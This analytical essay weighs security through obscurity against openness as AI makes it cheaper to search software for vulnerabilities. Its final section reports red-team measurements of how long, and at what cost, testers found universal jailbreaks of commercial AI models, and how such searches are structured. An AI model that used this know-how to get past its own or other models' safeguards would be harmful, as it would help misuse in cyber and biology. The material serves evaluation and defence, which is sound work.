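- A bad hacker is more likely to be the first finder in a closed system than in an open one.

The second result also requires the most strongly motivated hackers to be disproportionately bad. Park and Park extended both results to many systems with different values and costs, and in that setting both results require this condition. They also showed that it makes little difference if hackers decide whether to report or exploit a flaw only after finding it. Hackers who would choose to report then count as "good" in the model, provided the rewards for exploitation are suitably skewed towards the high end.

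Park and Park considered one open and one closed system, with a fifth of the hackers bad, to see how many hackers are enough. In one case, finding a flaw is worth an average of 2 to bad hackers and 1.5 to good ones, and the most skilled hackers have twice the weight of the least skilled. An average of 24 hackers is enough if the closed system costs 2 to examine, and 14 if it costs 0.5. These averages rise to 4,303 and 187 when good hackers value a find almost as much as bad ones (1.9) and the most skilled have five times the weight of the least skilled. All of these figures are upper limits, so fewer hackers may be enough. A popular web browser could easily attract a few dozen researchers, but a small firm's booking system might not attract any.

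The proofs also require that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. A tiny fraction is enough, and people who discover flaws by accident are some real examples. If examining a system costs every hacker even a little, the results may fail as the number of hackers becomes very large. Crowding then drives all but the most motivated hackers out of both kinds of system, so the mix of good and bad hackers can end up the same in each. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer with realistic numbers of hackers, but they support this with estimates rather than a proof. The no-cost condition matters for AI search because running a model on open code costs money.

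Little evidence from real systems is available to test the model. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the arguments against obscurity, partly because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its owner had kept it closed. Their theorems show that the traditional case for openness is coherent and follows from plausible incentives, but not how large the effect is for any particular product.

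### What happens when search gets cheap

AI is making some closed systems easier to examine. Companies often distribute programs only as machine code, and may obfuscate (scramble) the code to hide how it works. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs wrote that language models could recover source code from obfuscated programs "with real accuracy", in a post quoted by the security newsletter writer the grugq (2026). Elastic was also testing how cheaply a model could produce obfuscation designed to defeat it, so AI may make hiding cheaper too. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, treats how well AI search works on closed products as an open question, but expects it to work soon from a shipped copy without the source code.

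If AI cuts the cost of examining the closed system from 2 to 0.5 for everyone in the simplified example, the attacker expects a net gain of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the defender 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so both examine it. Secrecy no longer deters the defender, who now competes with the attacker to find flaws.

A lower search cost doesn't always help the defender. In this example, a cost above 5 deters both the attacker and the defender from searching, a cost between 1.5 and 5 deters only the defender, and a cost below 1.5 deters neither. A drop from 6 to 2 would therefore make searching worthwhile only for the attacker. Secrecy does the most harm when it discourages volunteers from searching but doesn't discourage criminals.

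The result changes again if hackers can choose between an open and a closed system. Suppose there are two equally skilled hackers, each with a one in five chance of being bad, and the other values stay the same. At a cost of 2, bad hackers always choose the closed system and good hackers always choose the open one. At a cost of 0.5, bad hackers still always choose the closed system, but good hackers now choose it one time in six, which crowds it enough that they gain nothing more by switching. Bad hackers then find 60% of the flaws discovered in the closed system, down from 100% at a cost of 2, while good hackers still find all of those discovered in the open system.

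So lowering the search cost narrows the gap between the two systems in this case without closing it, as the theorem would suggest. But the sorting becomes less believable as the cost approaches zero. At a cost of 0.01, a bad hacker gains only about 0.02 by choosing the closed system, on a find worth 10, and few people would choose a target for so little. AI may also let one person examine both systems at once. Park and Park find that everyone then examines every open system and decides about each closed one separately, much as in the simplified example.

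Cheaper search also attracts more searchers, which can drive defenders out. If ten equally skilled searchers examine the closed system, each wins a tenth of the time. At a search cost of 0.5, an attacker expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and stays, while a defender expects 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and leaves. Defenders stay only if the cost falls faster than their chance of winning does as more searchers join.

Park and Park discuss how AI might affect incentives but leave a proper model to future work. They expect AI to increase the number of hackers, and suggest that it could raise the rewards of attacking by making flaws easier to exploit, or lower the rewards of reporting by leaving more reported flaws unfixed. Either change in rewards would strengthen their case for openness. In discussing AI, they do not consider that it might make closed systems easier to examine, which is the change most likely to weaken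 their case.

Their model also leaves out what happens after a flaw is found. It counts a good hacker's win as a success because it assumes the owner will repair the flaw, but a report protects nobody until the owner acts on it. If reports pile up and researchers lose interest, the value of a find to the defender in the two-person example might fall from 3 to below 1. The defender would then stay away even at a cost of 0.5. The assumption is even weaker for jailbreaks, which are harder for a developer to repair than ordinary bugs.

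Cheap computing also will not remove every cost that a defender faces. A researcher who examines a product without permission may be sued, and Park and Park count this risk as part of what makes a system closed. In the model, good and bad hackers face the same cost, but someone already planning a crime has less reason to worry about breaking a licence agreement. If the search itself costs 0.5 and the threat of a lawsuit adds 1.5 for the defender alone, the defender still faces the original cost of 2 and stays out, while the attacker pays 0.5. An owner who threatens researchers can therefore give attackers most of the benefit of cheap search.

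Lack of access can have the same effect. If a service runs only on its owner's servers, a researcher may need permission to test it, while an attacker can probe it without asking. The owner can reduce this imbalance without publishing the design by clearly promising not to sue researchers, giving them test accounts and paying for valid reports. An attacker could misuse a test account, so the owner has to decide how much access to give and to whom.

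### Whether secrecy was doing the work

Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, offers a different explanation of why so much flawed software went unharmed. According to Sistany's account of Chlipala's essay *The End of Security Through Obscurity*, most software was safe mainly because experts had limited time. A small number of specialists worked where the market for unknown flaws made it worthwhile, and the rest of the software wasn't worth their trouble. Sistany calls this protection a subsidy that automated search takes away.

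The argument applies to both open and closed software. Suppose an expert would charge $10,000 to find a flaw in a small firm's booking system, and a criminal could make $2,000 from it. Nobody looks, even if the firm has published all its code. If an AI system can do the search for $200, the search becomes profitable, even though neither the design nor who can see it has changed. The scarcity of experts lowers the chance that anyone searches, whereas a secret design lowers the chance that a search succeeds.

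Others have made the same diagnosis. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Hacky Track*, the journalist Matteo Wong writes that lax security was more or less acceptable because flaws were hard to find and skilled hackers were few. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* emphasises that an AI agent "never gets bored" and will keep searching for as long as someone tells it to. The protocols whose flaws Anderson and Needham described fit this explanation, since they were public and specialists still missed some of the flaws for more than a decade. None of this measures how much protection came from the scarcity of skilled hackers and how much from secrecy, and the balance surely differs between a public code library and a bank's internal system.

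Chlipala's argument also helps reconcile Spafford with Park and Park. The larger theorems require enough hackers that both systems are likely to attract some. If five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that none does is below 1%. Much of the software Spafford had in mind probably attracted far fewer, so obscurity could protect it without contradicting the theorems. As AI adds searchers, the theorems apply to more software.

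Software owners can use AI too, and Chlipala expects developers to scan their own code before they release it. The owner of a closed product can search the full source code at little cost, while outsiders have only a shipped copy or a connection to a server. This advantage is a better argument for secrecy than the traditional ones. Park and Park's model has no owner who searches, so it cannot measure the advantage. The advantage will shrink for shipped products if AI can work equally well from machine code, but it may last longer for services whose code never leaves the owner's servers. It also depends on the owner searching for flaws and fixing them, which customers of a closed product have little way to check.

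Chlipala's other remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. If the proof rules out a whole category of flaw, attackers can't find any flaws of that kind, however easy searching becomes. Chlipala has worked on this for years, and every major web browser now includes cryptographic code from a project that Chlipala's group supported. Such proofs used to require years of expert effort. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude has proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and has also found bugs that people had missed for years.

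A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do, but it can't show that the specification is right. Sistany gives the example of designers who put a trust boundary in the wrong place, so that one part of a system accepts information it should check. If the specification contains the same mistake, the proof will succeed even though the program has the flaw.

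Sistany and Chlipala also disagree about older software. Chlipala leaves legacy systems and untrained teams to later work, while Sistany considers them the largest part of the problem, because most running software was never written against a specification. Anthropic's results suggest that some existing code can be given proofs, but someone still has to choose the code and do the work. An old closed product that its owner no longer maintains may get neither a scan nor a proof, while anyone with a copy can still search it for flaws.

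## How much of what is there automated search finds in software

AI can now scan much of the software that experts never had time to examine. How much protection an obscure flaw loses depends on how thorough each scan is. Once anyone ran a scan that found every flaw in a program, an obscure flaw would be as exposed as an obvious one. The evidence from 2026 better fits scans that each find a small and different share of the flaws, in which case a particular flaw can survive many scans. However, newer models find far more flaws than older ones did.

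### How a model searches code

A large program has too much code for a model to read closely in one go, so a program built around the model, called a harness, divides up the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) outlines a harness that the company gives to some security teams. It helps a model map the code, start several copies of itself that scan different parts, sort the results and write reports. Many of the flaws that the copies propose aren't real, so they need checking. A second model can reread the code and look for reasons a flaw isn't real, or the harness can run the code on an input that should trigger the flaw.

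Memory errors are the easiest flaws to check. A program commits one when, for example, it writes past the end of the space it has reserved or keeps using memory after giving it up. A testing tool stops the program when this happens and reports where the error occurred. The model can therefore try an input, see whether the program crashed, and repeat this as often as it needs to. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls such a check a "task verifier" and says that these checks helped Anthropic's model find flaws in the Firefox browser.

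Other flaws don't crash the program, which keeps running normally even when it shows a file to the wrong person or one of its protections has stopped working. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues Claude found across 25 projects included protections that were off without any sign of it. To recognise a flaw like that, a searcher has to know what the program is supposed to do.

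Anthropic's published results lean towards flaws that are easy to check. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists the CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) from its search of open-source software. In early November, about two-thirds of these were memory errors, partly because many of the projects use C, a language in which such errors are common. The rest include ways to log in without a password and faulty checks of digital certificates, so models also find flaws that cause no crash.

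Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how much harder logic bugs are to find. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow but that often nobody has written down. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code for 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in four open-source projects. The model had three runs at each bug, and a bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently.

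The best method, having the model review the code as an agent, found 11 of the 21 bugs. When the researchers told the model which rule the code should follow, it found 20, so the main obstacle for the model was working out what the program should do. Newer models are better at this. Without being told the rule, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, found five of the bugs, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many machine-generated inputs, found none without the rule and one with it.

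### Firefox and Project Glasswing

Firefox is a demanding test because people have examined it for years. Ben Asher and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for old Firefox vulnerabilities, and it reproduced many of them. Its training data might have described some of those, so the team then had it search the current version, where any vulnerability it found would be new.

After twenty minutes, the model found a memory error in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. By the time the researchers had checked and reported it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Within two weeks, the search found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The other 90 or so reports did not concern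 security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A crash shows that a program has a bug, but an attacker can't necessarily exploit it.

Opus 4.6 was worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it built working exploits for only two of them, and those worked only because the test setup left out some of the browser's defences. Later models are much better at building exploits.

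A few weeks later, Mozilla tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. If most of these were already present when Opus 4.6 did its search, the 22 it found were less than a tenth of the combined total. The comparison is imperfect because the searches may have differed in effort and coverage as well as in the model. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the first 22 that Firefox had few flaws left.

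Mozilla's result is one of many that Anthropic reported from Project Glasswing, a programme it launched in April 2026 in which organisations that make important software use Mythos models to search their own code. In the first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 at those levels. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, a Microsoft slide on SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, listed 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs that Mythos had uncovered in April alone.

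Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The reviewers prioritize the candidates that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Human review is the slow step, so the number of confirmed flaws depends more on the reviewers' capacity than on how many flaws the models can find.

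In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a less favorable assessment. Garrity counts 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. Garrity also questions the 94% figure. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

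Both sides' figures are compatible because the curl developers used a stricter standard than Anthropic. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as confirmed if the outside firm thinks the bug is real, even if the software's maintainers then decide it isn't worth fixing. The 0.5% figure is a poor measure of what AI search can find, because most of Anthropic's findings are still unpublished and many other people search with AI. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

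### A flaw in six hours

An untrained person can find a software flaw using free AI models. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used a laptop and two free models to find, test and report a flaw in a WordPress plugin (an add-on for websites) with more than 40,000 active installations. This took six hours, and an outside security company confirmed the flaw within a day.

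Otto's choice of target helped. On a model's advice, he picked an active, complex plugin of a type that often has problems, and avoided abandoned software and heavily studied systems such as Linux. Any flaw would do, which is the attacker's advantage in Anderson's example of the million bugs. The result is good evidence that a beginner can now find a flaw somewhere, but little evidence of how likely a beginner is to find a particular flaw in a particular program. Other reporters who tried and failed would probably not have written about it.

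### Why the share is hard to measure

The number of flaws a search finds doesn't show what share it has found, because nobody knows the total. Researchers can instead test models on known flaws, as the CyberGym benchmark does. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models scored under 20% on CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. According to Antipov's *95,95% против одной модели* (2026), Microsoft and Wiz reached 95.95% by combining several models.

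CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, so those scores don't show that AI now finds almost every flaw. The benchmark leaves out flaws that nobody has found, which may well be harder to detect. Anthropic's test with logic bugs has the same limitation.

Researchers can also judge how complete a search is without a list of known flaws, by running several independent searches on the same code and comparing what they find. The more the findings overlap, the fewer flaws within the searches' reach probably remain unfound.

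### Three models on the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of this kind. Its press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three popular open-source projects, with the same harness for each model. Echo sells a product that searches code with several models at once, so it benefits from a finding that one model isn't enough.

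The models raised 446 potential flaws. Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems in code that an attacker couldn't reach, as Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains. That left 121 distinct issues:

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model only | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

All three models had agreed on eight issues before the filtering, which removed seven of them. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is real, because the models can make the same mistake.

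Some of the 121 are probably not real flaws either. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues the models had rated high or critical. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie said in an interview in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work at all. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings, so some of the 13 may be real flaws that it could not exploit.

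Other comparisons also found low overlap, though most come from companies that sell security services or tools. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* sorted the findings of four models into 53 categories of flaw, and only two categories appeared in all four models' results. SRLabs had not checked that the findings were real, and had run one model on only one of the two programs tested. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a vendor's report on AI security tools. *AI Experiment Notes*, from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), describes a small test in which three models reported 15, 13 and 13 issues in the same code. The lists did not fully match, partly because one model split similar problems into separate findings. Such differences in counting can make overlap look lower than it is.

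### Estimating what all three missed

Ecologists have long used the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of animal populations, a method known as capture-recapture. For example, they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 50 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the lake holds about 200 fish. If only five do, it holds about 2,000.

The statistician Anne Chao extended the idea to several samples in which some animals are harder to catch than others. Applied to code, each scan is a sample, and each flaw has some probability p that a scan will find it. After three scans, the expected numbers of flaws are

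- found by none: Σ(1 − p)³
- found by exactly one: 3 Σp(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: 3 Σp²(1 − p)

where each sum covers all the flaws. Whatever the individual values of p, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then implies that the expected number found by none is at least the square of the number found once, divided by three times the number found twice. Chao's formula adds this minimum to the number of flaws found. For Echo's results it gives

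121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288.

On this estimate, the code contains at least 288 issues, and the three models together found at most about 42% of them. The sample is small, and the usual 95% interval for the total is about 210 to 420 issues, which would mean the models found between 29% and 57% of them.

The numbers also fit a simple case in which there are 288 equally hard issues and each model has a one in six chance of finding each. We would then expect about 100 issues to be found by only one model, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three. But different assumptions can produce the same counts, and three of them affect how far the 42% can be trusted.

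False findings raise the estimated total because models often make different mistakes, which add to the 100 issues that only one model found. If 24 of those 100 were false, which is roughly the failure rate in Echo's exploit tests, the estimate would fall to 193 and the share found would rise to 50%. If half were false, the models would have found 63% of about 113 real flaws.

The formula also treats the three models as interchangeable. If each specialises in different flaws, they will overlap very little even when they have found nearly everything. In the extreme case, where each finds every flaw of its own kind and no others, the formula would give an infinite number of undiscovered flaws when there were none. So the claim that the models found "at most" 42% holds only if they don't specialise much. There is some sign that they do. Saggie described a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3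 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

The true total could also be far higher than the estimate, because some flaws may be easy for all three models and others nearly impossible for any of them. The formula allows for differences in difficulty, but it gives only a minimum. Echo ran each model once per project, so its data can't separate these effects. Several runs of each model would help show how much of the difference between models is chance.

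The estimate is therefore rough, but the data are hard to reconcile with a claim that one model finds every flaw. Even if half of the single-model issues were false and the three models had together found all the real ones, 71 real issues would remain, and only one of them appeared in all three lists.

### How often people found the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 also found little overlap between the software flaws that different human researchers discovered. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that in a typical year outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. At that rate, 44% would become public within ten years.

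Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and concluded that a second party found 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. The two studies measured different things. RAND's method could not detect a second finder who kept quiet, while Herr and colleagues studied software that many researchers were examining at the same time. Both figures also date from when experts' time was scarce, and Chlipala considers that scarcity the main reason most flawed software came to no harm.

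In Echo's data, the models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it. For each find, two other models could have found the same issue, and they did so in 46 of these 286 opportunities. So if one model found an issue, a given other model also found it about 16% of the time. That is close to the yearly rate in the study by Herr and colleagues and nearly three times RAND's, but it came from one scan instead of a year of work by many people. The populations differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, if one scan is about as likely to rediscover a flaw as a year of work used to be, many scans by different people could make rediscovery likely within weeks, which affects how long a finder can safely keep a flaw quiet.

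### Cheap search with little overlap

Echo spent about $303 on the Mythos scans, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol's and $22 on GLM-5.3's. Excluding the cost of testing, the $355 total comes to around $11 for each of the 31 issues that tests confirmed as severe. Search can be this cheap even though each scan misses most of what the others find, because finding some flaw is much easier than finding a given one. If a program has 1,000 flaws and a scan finds 5% of them, it returns 50 but has a 95% chance of missing any particular flaw. A second independent scan also returns 50, but on average only two or three will be the same.

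Recognising a flaw is also easier than searching for it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a study by the security firm AISLE did not show that a cheap model would find the same flaws as Mythos if given a large codebase and a simple request. People had cited the study as evidence that cheap models could match Mythos. For *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep gave five models a whole file containing a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that Mythos had found. Each model had eight tries, and none gave a completely correct answer. One model pointed to the right function all eight times, but only once as its main finding.

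Whether repeated scans would eventually find a flaw depends on why the earlier ones missed it. If each scan has an independent one in six chance of finding it, as in the simple picture of Echo's data, ten scans find it 84% of the time and 25 scans, which cost $750 at $30 each, find it 99% of the time. If instead each scan has a one in three chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws and no chance of finding those in the other half, a single scan finds as many flaws on average as before, but repeated scans never find more than half.

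Repeated runs of one model seem to be closer to the second case, at least for familiar kinds of flaw. The security company Snyk ran Claude five times on the same JavaScript code and compared the results with a reference list from its own scanner. Claude found 158 of the listed items at least once, and 134 of those (85%) in all five runs. Even the best model setup found only 81% of the list. Claude's other findings varied more from run to run, so repetition may help more with unusual flaws, although it will also produce more false alarms.

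Anthropic's records also show that its own searches overlap. By November 2026 it had marked about 1,670 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger of findings as duplicates, meaning that they report the same bug as another of its own findings. At least in this ledger, then, the number doesn't measure rediscovery by outsiders, although VulnCheck took the duplicates for flaws that other people had found and fixed first. Some duplicates may come from a single scan that reported one bug in two places.

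Switching models or changing the search method will probably uncover more new flaws than repeating the same scan. PentesterLab (2026) compared agents that each searched an assigned part of the code with agents that could share findings and decide together where to look. The two approaches found surprisingly few of the same flaws. The coordinated group also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that it was not close to finding them all.

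As models improve, separate scans should overlap more on the flaws that today's models only sometimes find. If two independent scans each find 70% of those flaws, each also finds 70% of what the other found, compared with 16% in Echo's data. A flaw that one person found with such a model would not stay private for long once others scanned the same code. But better models also find flaws that no earlier model could, and the first scans to find those may again overlap little. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had, and nobody yet knows how many both missed.

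## What it costs to find a jailbreak

Testers of AI safeguards report search effort, meaning the hours, computing or money it took to find a jailbreak. Counting flaws is a reasonable way to compare searches of ordinary software, but it is less useful for AI safeguards because expert testers nearly always find some way through. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak in every one whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A pass-or-fail test would fail all the tested systems, and would not distinguish a safeguard that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts a week.

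In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It aims to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort" to discover them. Its case for releasing the model therefore depends partly on an estimate of how much effort the search takes.

### Hours of expert time

The institute timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. It took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Part of the increase arose because the expert only had to find and apply an already public jailbreak on the earlier system, while the later one required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice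 would take far longer.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains, and the same model can be much weaker in others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the head of the institute's red team (the group that plays the attacker) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Breaking the latest models took from 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

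The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work each company does on its safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Open-weight models are especially hard to defend because anyone who downloads one can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

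In a later test, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). This result and the earlier seven-hour one concern different systems and different kinds of misuse, so the similar times don't show that progress stopped. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

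### The tests of GPT-5.6

The institute and OpenAI worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the institute tried again. According to the system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

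OpenAI gave the testers information that an outside attacker would lack: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous answers, and live reports of what the classifiers had flagged. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because it tests the safeguards against an enemy who knows the design. But an outsider using the same methods without that information would probably need more hours than the system card reports. Nobody has published the difference, which would measure how much protection OpenAI gets from keeping the design secret.

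OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

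A very large automated search produced an attack that mostly failed, while a few experts found working jailbreaks within hours. The comparison is loose because the system card gives no matching success rate for the institute's jailbreaks. Still, attackers clearly don't always need 700,000 GPU-hours to find a jailbreak.

Computing time is also a poor way to compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated search. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking programs, which had also become more efficient, so it doesn't necessarily mean the search was less thorough. The search again found new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

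Astra does seem harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make. Another OpenAI test accounts for this by giving the attacker a limited number of attempts and counting the model as safe only if it withstands all of them.

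### FAR.AI's cost measure

A price in dollars is easier to compare across companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), released in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives such prices. The researchers tested each model on 360 harmful requests, split equally across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were technical questions with little innocent use, reviewed by outside experts. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

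The attacks came from a set of 67 basic techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The team first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72 requests in the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72, which rules out one-off successes.

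| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

Each average is the total spent on a model's queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5's weakest domain, cyber, the average was $24. According to the technical results, $58 buys a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes that amount as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

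An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an average over dozens can mislead. If a search turns up twenty variants of one trick, the average cost is low even though the trick may have been hard to find. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first jailbreak, which is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for near-duplicates. For Grok 4.5 this gives $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber. Cyber, the cheapest domain on average, is thus the most expensive of the four in which the team found anything. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variants of each other.

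The estimate also assumes that the attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests, then tests only the promising ones on about a hundred. An attacker who skipped the first test would pay about $6,200 instead of $581 to find a first cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Knowing which techniques tend to work also helps. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

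AI graders decided which answers counted as harmful. Checked against human judgements, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones, rising to a third in biology. If they missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, even one that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly across jailbreaks, because ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 did count as universal. Still, the graders' misses make the zeros in biology weaker evidence of good safeguards than they look.

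### When a search finds nothing

The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from failed attempts, so interpreting it requires some statistics. Suppose that one candidate in 500 works and that each test costs $0.10. A searcher who picks candidates at random will need 500 tests on average to find one that works, which costs $50. But one searcher in ten will succeed within 53 tests, for about $5, and one in twenty will need more than about 1,500 tests, costing over about $150.

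Now suppose that nobody knows the success rate p, and that n random candidates have all failed. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p. At a cost of c per test, the expected cost of finding a jailbreak is c/p, which is then at least

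c ÷ (3/n) = cn/3.

If 1,500 candidates fail at $0.10 each, the success rate is probably no higher than 1 in 500, which would make the expected cost of finding a jailbreak at least $50.

Since cn is what the testers spent, the bound is always a third of that. If they double their budget and still find nothing, the bound doubles even though the model hasn't changed. FAR.AI's calculation has more parts but uses the same rule when there are no successes. It gives the same bound, about $14,200, for every model and domain where the team found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. We therefore can't tell from this number whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

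Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but that figure is a lower bound on the average cost. Some attackers would get lucky and spend much less. When many people search separately, the cost to the luckiest one matters most.

A test that finds no jailbreaks doesn't rule them out, even within FAR.AI's own set of attacks. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, up to 0.3% of the whole set could still work. In a set of 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Finding one by blind search would be expensive, but someone who knew where to look could do it quickly.

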